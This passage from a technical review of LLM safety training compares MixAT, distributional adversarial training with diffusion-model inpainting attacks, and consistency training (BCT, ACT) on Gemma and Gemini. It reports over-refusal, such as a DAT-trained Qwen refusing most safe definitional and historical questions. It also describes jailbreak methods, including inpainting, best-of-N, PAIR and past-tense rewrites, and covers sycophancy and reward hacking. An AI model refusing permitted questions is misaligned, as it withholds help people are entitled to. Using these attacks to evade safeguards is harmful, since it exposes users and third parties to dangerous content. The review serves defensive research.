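| MixAT, $\alpha = 1$ | None | 93.6 | 12.5 |

The two models that never trained on plain harmful requests kept nearly all of their compliance. Every other model lost some, and most lost around half. This makes sense if training on plain requests teaches a model to refuse anything similar to a short, blunt request. XSTest's safe questions are also short and blunt, and many differ from a harmful request by only a word or two. Persuasive paraphrases are longer, so learning to refuse anything similar to them may affect short questions less. It might instead make the model refuse long, earnest, harmless requests, which XSTest doesn't contain.

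MixAT with $\alpha = 1$ had a slightly lower worst-case attack success rate than the default of $\alpha = 0.5$, and it answered 93.6% of the safe questions in XSTest instead of 74%. However, 7.5% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with none for the default. If these results hold up, 0.5 is a poor default. But they come from a single run on one model, and the spread between random seeds is wide enough that the advantage on XSTest could be partly luck.

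### Fixed attacks and adjustable adapters

Generating all the training attacks in advance against the original model roughly doubled the worst-case attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, to 52.5% in the paper's text and 55% in its table. On Zephyr, the rate rose less, from 15% to 25%. Llama's compliance on XSTest was also higher with the fixed attacks, at 56% instead of 40%, so part of the difference in attack success reflects the trade-off between robustness and compliance.

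This experiment froze both the paraphrases and the perturbations, so it can't show which of them needs to be regenerated. The perturbations seem more likely, because they are computed from the model's own gradients and stop working as soon as the model learns to resist them. PAP rewrites requests according to a list of techniques, without using the target model's responses.

The last experiment needs no further training. MixAT leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product it adds to them. Anyone who has the adapter can make its effect stronger or weaker by multiplying it by a number $\lambda$:

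$$W = W_0 + \lambda A B.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the model as trained. The team tried values up to 1.5 with the MixAT and CAT versions of Zephyr. As $\lambda$ rose, attacks succeeded less often and usefulness declined, and above 1 both models began to refuse too much. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Its ASR fell faster than CAT's as $\lambda$ rose, while its usefulness was about the same as CAT's or better. This comparison is stronger evidence for MixAT than any single row of the main table because it covers several values of $\lambda$.

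## Training on prompts sampled from a diffusion language model

MixAT trains on 40 kinds of persuasion and on small perturbations around them, but people can reword a request in far more ways. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this kind of gap is the main weakness of earlier adversarial training. They say existing methods are good at finding the worst small change near each training prompt, but the training prompts cover too few of the prompts people could write. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a second language model to write a much wider range of prompts.

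### What a fixed set of prompts leaves out

The diagnosis rests on two averages of the same quantity. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the worst-case loss over the permitted perturbations of the prompt's embeddings. *Population robust risk* is the average of this loss over $q$, the distribution of prompts and answers in natural language. *Empirical robust risk* is its average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

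$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta).$$

Developers care about population risk, but training can only lower empirical risk directly. Suppose a training set contains 100 harmful requests, all in the present tense. The past-tense version of a request may be too far away for the small perturbations used in adversarial training to reach. It then adds nothing to empirical risk, but it counts towards population risk because people often write questions in the past tense. The model can therefore do perfectly in training and still answer the past-tense version. More varied prompts might fix this, but a better search for perturbations wouldn't.

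Past-tense rewrites also work on many models, while a GCG suffix often works only on the model it was optimised against. Hu and colleagues call prompts like these rewrites "data-specific", because they exploit something that models share from training on much the same text.

Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, provides some independent support for this diagnosis. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) added an adaptive attacker's prompts to the training data of a small Qwen model. Attacks like those in the training data succeeded less often, but the model became no more robust to other strategies. The attacker had settled on two templates, so its prompts added little variety.

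### Writing a prompt to fit an answer

DAT needs prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer, which means sampling from

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}.$$

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue a prompt with an answer but has no direct way to write a prompt that fits a given answer. Attacks such as GCG and PAIR therefore have to search, trying one prompt after another.

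A diffusion language model can fill in text in any order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA on ordinary text. For each passage, the training program picks a rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Because any token can be hidden, the model is trained equally to predict earlier text from later text and later text from earlier text. To generate text, it starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, blanking out some of its predictions again along the way.

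In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used this ability for an attack they call inpainting. They fix the opening of a harmful answer and have a diffusion model fill in the prompt before it. If the answer begins to explain how to build a bomb, the prompt might be a chemistry question, a request for a scene in a thriller, or a question about how saboteurs built bombs in a past war. The method doesn't start from a clean prompt, so its output need not be a paraphrase of anything.

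The attack works poorly with diffusion models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA this way, they hid only tokens in the answer, so the model was no longer trained to fill in prompts. DAT therefore uses the version of LLaDA from before this fine-tuning.

Inpainting never consults the model under attack and makes up for this with volume. If a proportion $\alpha$ of the sampled prompts would break a model, the chance that at least one of $N$ prompts does so is

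$$1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 in 500, the chance that at least one of about a thousand prompts succeeds is 87%. Lüdke and colleagues also sent 100 prompts per request to OpenAI's GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, and got harmful answers to 53% of the requests. Best-of-N, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization, got harmful answers to 13%.

### How DAT trains a model

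Hu and colleagues began with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training data and the opening of a compliant answer to each. They used LLaDA to generate about a thousand prompts to fit each opening. They then gave these prompts to the model they wanted to protect, scored its responses with the StrongREJECT judge, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per request, or 1,600 in all.

Training then adds embedding perturbations to these prompts, as in CAT. With $p_{\text{diff}}$ for the diffusion model and $\tilde{y}$ for a refusal, the objective is

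$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)} \Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first part combines the away and toward losses under the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the search finds. The formula leaves out the filtering, which in practice keeps only the prompts that work on the target model.

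The second part penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations from UltraChat. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model being trained with the original model, $\theta_0$. Training therefore doesn't depend on the quality of UltraChat's own answers. As with CAT's utility data, the penalty protects the model's behaviour only on prompts like those in UltraChat.

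Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number of search steps limits the attack (20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen). The choice of training prompts still matters because a few dozen steps don't find the true worst case. With an unlimited search, an attacker could turn any prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length. The choice of training prompts would then hardly matter, which would undermine the argument for DAT.

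### A bound on the difference in risk

The paper includes a theorem on how much risk the diffusion model's prompts could miss. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ be the average robust loss when the diffusion model writes the prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\varepsilon$ be at least the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer and the natural prompts for that answer. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts.) Then

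$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

For example, let $M = 5$. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts people would naturally write for each harmful answer are in the past tense, and that the diffusion model never uses the past tense but otherwise matches the distribution of people's prompts. Then $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the two risks can differ by at most $2 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 1$.

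Suppose that after training, the model has the worst possible loss, $5$, on every past-tense prompt and the best possible loss, $-5$, on all other prompts. The risk on the diffusion model's prompts is $-5$, and the population risk is $0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 5 = -4$. The difference is exactly 1, which the theorem allows. But the model fails on every past-tense prompt, and an attacker who notices this will use only past-tense prompts. The failure that motivated DAT can therefore persist even when the gap in average risk is small.

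The assumptions are also hard to meet, because DAT's loss includes the same unbounded away loss as CAT's. Hu and colleagues suggest clipping the loss between $-M$ and $M$, but in their own training they removed the cut-offs that CAT had used, because this improved robustness.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, later tested the released DAT version of Qwen and found that the log-probability of harmful answers had dropped by an average of 105.8 per token. Making a token a thousand times less likely lowers its log-probability by only about 7. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem would allow a difference of 20. The theorem applies to a clipped loss computed on the finished model, but DAT doesn't minimise that loss.

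Both risks must also use the same distribution of harmful answers. The paper's main text defines population risk over all natural language, most of which is harmless, and the bound doesn't follow from that definition. Even with a perfect generator of prompts for harmful answers, we can't infer the average loss on harmless text such as recipes and small talk. The appendix fixes this by restricting population risk to harmful answers in their natural proportions, and the proof then works.

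However, the 100 answer openings used in training come from a benchmark and are unlikely to reflect those proportions. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts for each opening also changes the distribution, and the resulting 1,600 prompts are a finite sample. The theorem doesn't cover any of these sources of error. Hu and colleagues also don't estimate $\varepsilon$, so the bound can't provide a guarantee for any particular model. It is better read as an argument that a more faithful generator should help. Some evidence supports this, since Lüdke and colleagues found that diffusion models with more pre-training broke robust models more often.

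### Results on Llama and Qwen

Hu and colleagues tested their models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The direct attack sends the plain request 1,000 times and succeeds if any of the model's randomly varying responses is harmful. Best-of-N also makes 1,000 attempts, and inpainting uses 1,024 prompts. The table's last three columns give compliance with XSTest's safe questions and scores on two ability tests. All figures in the table are percentages.

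| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 53.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 52.0 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
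| **Qwen2.5 14B**, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 58.4 |

DAT's worst-case ASR was 36% on Llama and 18% on Qwen, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT, the best of the earlier methods. Some of the successes may be false positives, because an attack with a thousand tries gives the judge a thousand chances to mislabel a harmless answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this problem for best-of-N.

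On Llama, DAT and CAT lowered the share of safe XSTest questions answered by the same amount, about 20 points, so DAT's wider range of prompts brought no further over-refusal. On Qwen, DAT lowered the share by 28 points, 8 more than CAT. It also lowered Qwen's score on ARC's easier questions from 86.2% to 81.6%, compared with 85.6% after CAT. The XSTest figures are comparable only within this table, because Llama 3 8B without adversarial training answered 98% of the same questions in *MIXAT*'s test and 66% here.

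The "diffusion prompts only" model was trained on the same kind of prompts as DAT, but without perturbing their embeddings. It resisted inpainting well, but best-of-N still broke it on 88% of requests. CAT stopped best-of-N completely but failed against inpainting. DAT stopped best-of-N and most inpainting attacks, which supports the claim that a model needs both varied prompts and perturbations. The perturbations didn't help against inpainting, where DAT's ASR was 9 points higher than the "diffusion prompts only" model's. With 100 requests and one run of each, that difference could easily be noise.

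Hu and colleagues also made Llama more or less cautious by changing the weight of the KL penalty and the number of search steps. At similar levels of compliance on XSTest, DAT models resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT models. Even a DAT model that answered nearly as many safe questions as the original Llama was about as resistant as models trained with the earlier methods. This comparison across settings is better evidence than a single pair of scores, but it covers only one attack.

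### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues varied the number of different prompts per harmful request in Llama's training data. As the number rose from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%. They trained every model for the same number of updates, so the improvement probably came from the variety of prompts and not from longer training.

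The main table gives 32% for inpainting against Llama trained with DAT, also on 16 prompts per request. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The models in this experiment answered fewer safe questions than the one in the table, so they may have been more likely to refuse requests in general.

Another experiment compared training on the 16 prompts per request that were most effective at drawing out the harmful answer with training on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance on harmless questions, inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. Its success rate was 54% after training on a single good prompt per request, so training on one effective prompt protected the model better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

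Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that effective prompts make better training data than ineffective ones. All the prompts came from the same diffusion model, and the ineffective ones may have been garbled or off-topic. A test of whether prompts need to be natural would have to compare natural prompts with equally effective unnatural ones, such as prompts with GCG suffixes.

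### Whether the protection extends to other rewordings

Inpainting, the strongest attack in these tests, also generated DAT's training prompts. The test used different harmful requests, so DAT did generalise to new requests, but CAT and MixAT had not trained on inpainted prompts. The large gap in worst-case ASR comes mostly from this attack. On Llama, GCG, PAIR, best-of-N and the direct attack succeeded on 8%, 8%, 0% and 2% of requests against DAT, and on 4%, 13%, 0% and 0% against CAT, so the two performed similarly on these attacks. The Qwen results are more encouraging, because DAT did better than CAT against PAIR and best-of-N.

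Hu and colleagues begin their paper by citing past-tense rewrites and translations as examples of what earlier training missed, but they report no test of DAT against either. LLaDA might produce many past-tense prompts or hardly any. The results show that DAT covers much more of the range of prompts this kind of generator produces, but they don't show that it covers the prompts people write.

PAIR is a useful check because it also produces readable prompts, but it gets them from an ordinary language model that revises its attempts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models on the same 100 requests, and their version of PAIR succeeded much more often than the version in the original tests. Each cell below gives the original attack success rate, then the retested one, in percent.

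| Model | PAIR | Inpainting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 30 / 70 | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8 / 38 | 32 / 15 | 36 / 47 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 45 / 92 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 0 / 35 | 14 / 11 | 18 / 44 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues were testing DAT as a rival to their own method, but their version of PAIR was also far stronger against the models without DAT, so they don't seem to have tested DAT more harshly. DAT still roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Llama and cut it by more than half on Qwen, so some of the protection extends to prompts from another source. Inpainting was the stronger attack on both models without DAT, but with DAT, PAIR succeeded about three times as often as inpainting on Qwen and more than twice as often on Llama. This would be expected if DAT had taught the models to resist its own generator's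 prompts better than rewordings in general.

Inpainting is also a static attack, so even its success rates are lower bounds. Lüdke and colleagues point to later work that trains the diffusion model to generate more effective attacks. Hu and colleagues didn't test DAT against a generator that had adapted to it.

### One refusal for everything

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also sampled 100,000 responses from the DAT version of Qwen to plain harmful requests, and 99.66% were identical. Before DAT, the model's most common response made up 0.03%. Training had made the model's stock refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that," more likely and differently worded refusals far less likely.

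A refusal this narrow can be fragile. When the researchers forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, direct refusals almost disappeared. The model occasionally complied, but more often it repeated itself or stopped. Such broken text doesn't help an attacker, but it suggests that DAT had taught the model how to begin a response and much less about how to continue after a compliant beginning.

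The DAT version of Qwen refused harmless questions too. In the retest, it answered 50% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 84% for the untrained model. It refused 22 of the 25 questions that use violent language in a safe context, such as a video game, and 19 of the 25 that ask for a definition. The method was meant to stop people from disguising harmful requests as questions about history, but it also made the model refuse 14 of the 25 real questions about historical events, none of which the untrained model had refused.

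## Consistency training on Gemma and Gemini models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model towards a refusal they had written in advance. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had each model write its own. They trained four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, to respond to wrapped prompts as the models already responded to clean ones. On Flash, the more effective of their two methods cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Flash also started refusing many harmless requests.

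### Earlier uses of the idea

The general idea, consistency regularisation, is older than today's chat models. It trains a model to make the same prediction for an input and for a version altered in a way that shouldn't change the answer, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) applied this to text classification, partly through back-translation, which *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes as translating an example into another language and back. This produces paraphrases, but they aren't adversarial because they aren't selected for their effect on the model.

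Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to chat models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They mainly targeted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through multiple-choice questions, then trained it to give the same reasoning when the user had suggested an answer. They chose the suggested answer at random, so the model couldn't learn that the user was always wrong.

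Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this effect to 3 points. Across eight biases that were not in the training data, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. Training the model on its own answers to clean questions alone reduced it only to 38, so most of the improvement came from pairing those answers with wrapped prompts.

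Chua and colleagues worded the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways. The average reduction on the other biases was 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording, so varied wording helped here, as it did for DAT. But learning to ignore the added suggestion did not make the model more consistent when the question itself was reworded. Across ten paraphrases of each question, the entropy of its answers went from 1.01 bits to 1.10.

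### Copying the model's answer

Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks as well as sycophancy. In the bomb example, the model learns to answer the fictional version with the refusal it gave to the plain request.

With $x$ for the clean prompt, $\hat{x}$ for the wrapped one and $\theta_0$ for the model's original parameters, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{x})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid\hat{x})\big], \qquad \text{where } \tilde{y}\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

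The training uses the "toward" loss from standard adversarial training, with the model's own answer as the target. It has no "away" loss and no inner search for a worse wrapper. The team generated the answers once and made a single pass through the data.

### Copying the model's activations

The team's second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the residual stream activations that the model computes while it reads the prompt. These are vectors, one for each token at each layer, that later layers add to. If the activations for the fictional bomb request matched those for the plain one, the model should respond to both in much the same way.

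The team first tested this without training. They recorded a small Gemma model's activations on a clean question and pasted them in while the model read a version containing a user's wrong suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the pasted activations. When they pasted activations in at only one middle layer, the model avoided it 65% of the time.

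ACT trains the model to produce these activations itself. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ be the activation vector at token position $t$ and layer $l$. The loss is the average squared distance

$$\ell_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the clean activations as a fixed target. Without it, training might also reduce the difference in the wrong direction, by making the model process the plain bomb request like the fictional one.

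Training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge, so ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the wrapped prompt is a role-play introduction followed by the plain request, these are the tokens of the request. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending may be only the end-of-prompt token. ACT then has few tokens to compare, though Irpan and colleagues report that it still reduced these jailbreaks somewhat.

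ACT trains the model's internal activations on the prompt and doesn't train on answers. BCT is easier to add to an existing training system because it doesn't need access to those activations.

### The jailbreak data and tests

The harmful requests came from HarmBench. The team wrapped each one in several ways, such as asking the model to play a role, adding adversarial text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the original model refused.

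Every pair therefore contains an attack that worked on the model being trained. DAT similarly keeps the prompts that worked best on its target.

For each method, the team tried several learning rates, which set the size of each training update, and chose the run that best balanced resisting attacks on HarmBench with answering harmless prompts from OR-Bench. They then measured ASR on two other sets: 1,068 prompts made by applying jailbreaks to harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset, and 2,040 human-annotated jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest. Some of the jailbreaks had been used in training and others were new, but the paper doesn't report separate results for the new ones.

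The team measured over-refusal with 86 questions from XSTest and 105 prompts from WildJailbreak, which are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

They compared BCT and ACT with two alternatives. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on two answers to the same prompt, making one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer was the model's refusal of the clean prompt, and the other was its harmful answer to the wrapped one. DPO therefore resembles BCT with an added loss that pushes the model away from the harmful answer. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on "stale" answers, written by an older model.

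### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

All figures are percentages. The last two columns average the two attack sets and the two harmless sets.

| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered | Mean ASR | Mean harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
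| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 | 5.8 | 73.8 |
| Stale answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 12.6 | 85.1 |

BCT cut the average ASR to a tenth of its original value, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts that Flash answered by 18 percentage points. The drop was 25 points on WildJailbreak and less than 12 on XSTest, a difference that the training data would predict. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts look like jailbreaks, and every jailbreak-like prompt in the training data was paired with a refusal, whereas XSTest's questions are short and plain. Flash seems to have learned to refuse prompts partly because they look like jailbreaks.

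The table shows only one BCT run, chosen by a rule that favoured large safety gains. Other settings gave smaller gains with less over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues left out the usual remedy for over-refusal, which is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, so that they could compare the methods in isolation. They expect that such data would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

DPO did about as well as BCT overall, so the results on Flash give little reason to prefer either. DPO answered fewer WildJailbreak prompts and more XSTest questions than BCT.

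ACT barely reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm but halved it on WildGuardTest, and it reduced answers to harmless prompts much less than BCT did. Combining ACT with BCT gave a mean attack success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless prompts, almost the same as BCT alone. The team suspects that BCT's training signal overwhelmed ACT's, which they had given a very small weight.

### Results on the Gemma models

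Each cell gives the mean ASR, then the mean share of harmless prompts answered, both in percent. The team did not run the stale-answer comparison on Gemma 2.

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | 9 / 80 | 19 / 82 | 12 / 76 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | 10 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 8 / 81 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 27 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 22 / 89 | 11 / 83 |
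| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 15 / 91 | 48 / 97 | 10 / 81 | 12 / 77 |

BCT caused a much smaller drop in the share of harmless prompts answered on these models than on Flash. On Gemma 3 27B, it removed more than three-quarters of successful attacks, while the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 4 points. DPO stopped slightly more attacks but lowered that share by 14 points. This comparison is the paper's clearest evidence for choosing BCT over DPO.

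ACT's results depended heavily on the model. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the attack success rate by two-thirds without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. It did not increase those refusals on the newer Gemma 3 models either, but around half of the attacks still worked. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT makes a model recognise some harmful prompts better but miss many others. It may also be a weaker intervention on some models, with fewer benefits and side effects.

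The two methods also produce different refusals. After BCT, Flash tended to decline directly. After ACT, it gave more explanation and played along more often without giving anything useful. For example, when asked to play a boastful expert and explain a step in making an illegal drug, it stayed in character but talked about the dangers. The team suggests that BCT narrows the range of responses because it trains on specific text, a milder version of what happened with DAT's stock refusal.

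ACT and BCT also changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways during training. As BCT taught the model to resist sycophancy, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. ACT barely made the clean answer more likely. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, where they compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that match other internal quantities. ACT and the new methods shared a pathway through the residual stream, while BCT changed the model in a separate direction.

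### The case for fresh answers

Irpan and colleagues prefer fresh training answers because stale ones can teach an outdated policy or make a model less capable. Outdated examples could have a large effect on the finished Gemini models. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual example answers. The resulting models scored much like the production versions on both unsafe answers and over-refusal, even though they had skipped later stages such as reinforcement learning.

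The evidence that fresh answers protect a model's abilities is mixed. The strongest support comes from the sycophancy experiments, which used much the same setup as Chua and colleagues. The stale answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each table cell gives the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on the same MMLU exam questions without a suggestion.

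| Model | Original | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
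| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT made every model less sycophantic. Accuracy stayed the same or rose on all four Gemma models and fell by about a point on Flash. Training Flash on GPT-3.5's answers lowered its accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic.

The jailbreak experiments showed no such pattern. Flash trained on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than it did after BCT, but it resisted fewer attacks. Gemma 3 27B trained on refusals from the older Gemma 2 resisted slightly more attacks than it did after BCT, but it refused far more harmless prompts. The team suggests that the older models may not have been outdated enough for their refusals to do much damage.

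After jailbreak training, all three models tested scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU with stale answers than with BCT. Flash scored 84.9% with stale answers and 85.4% with BCT, but the original Flash scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If the two sets of scores are comparable, jailbreak training with BCT lowered Flash's score by about five points, which the paper doesn't discuss. The Gemma 3 models show no such loss.

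Other studies differ on how much fresh answers help. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that models lost existing abilities even when trained on their own answers, if all those answers were generated before training began. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced this loss of abilities. Irpan and colleagues made only one pass, so their answers were already that fresh. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) later went further in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, generating answers throughout training.

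*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that training settings explain much of the forgetting that others attribute to training on answers from outside the model. In one experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered a model's score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9 more points on older tasks. The training answers came from an outside source under both the original and the changed settings.

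A simple explanation for Flash's 24-point drop is that it learned to answer more like GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. Poor settings are unlikely to be the cause, because Irpan and colleagues took accuracy into account when choosing the learning rate. The experiments are therefore good evidence against training on a far weaker model's answers, but they don't show that answers from a slightly older model do much harm.

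### When the clean answer is a bad guide

Consistency training relies on the model already behaving well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues' filter removes the cases where it doesn't, so the method doesn't address harmful requests that the model answers when asked plainly. A person or another model must also judge which responses are refusals, so the method still needs some supervision.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. They fine-tuned models to be sycophantic, then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 10 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT, although the BCT results varied too much between runs to be conclusive. Africa and Mani explain that their models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, unlike those of the models Irpan and colleagues used.

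Some faults got worse, but in models trained to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, BCT and ACT each reduced this behaviour by around 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of fault a model has before relying on the method.

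Even a good answer to the clean prompt can be the wrong one to copy, because the added text sometimes matters. Chua and colleagues tested their model on tasks that required it to repeat users' mistakes, and BCT lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model had learned to disregard what users said about an answer, and it was worse at following them when it should. Safety training could cause the same problem. When a novelist says a scene is for a thriller, this may be an excuse for a harmful request, but it may also tell the model what kind of answer would be useful. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and say their tests for this were not exhaustive.

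Their over-refusal figures are also imprecise because they come from so few harmless prompts. The 95% confidence interval for BCT's 75.5% on Flash runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. The drop from 93.8% is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences between methods could be noise. The judge adds further uncertainty. The team checked its refusal decisions on 104 responses, chosen to include many borderline cases, and agreed with 79% of them. They agreed with 91% of its decisions about harmful answers.

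The attack figures come from much larger samples, but all the attacks were static. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested both methods on five reasoning models against adaptive attacks and found BCT much less robust than ACT.

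## Consistency training tested by a trained attacker

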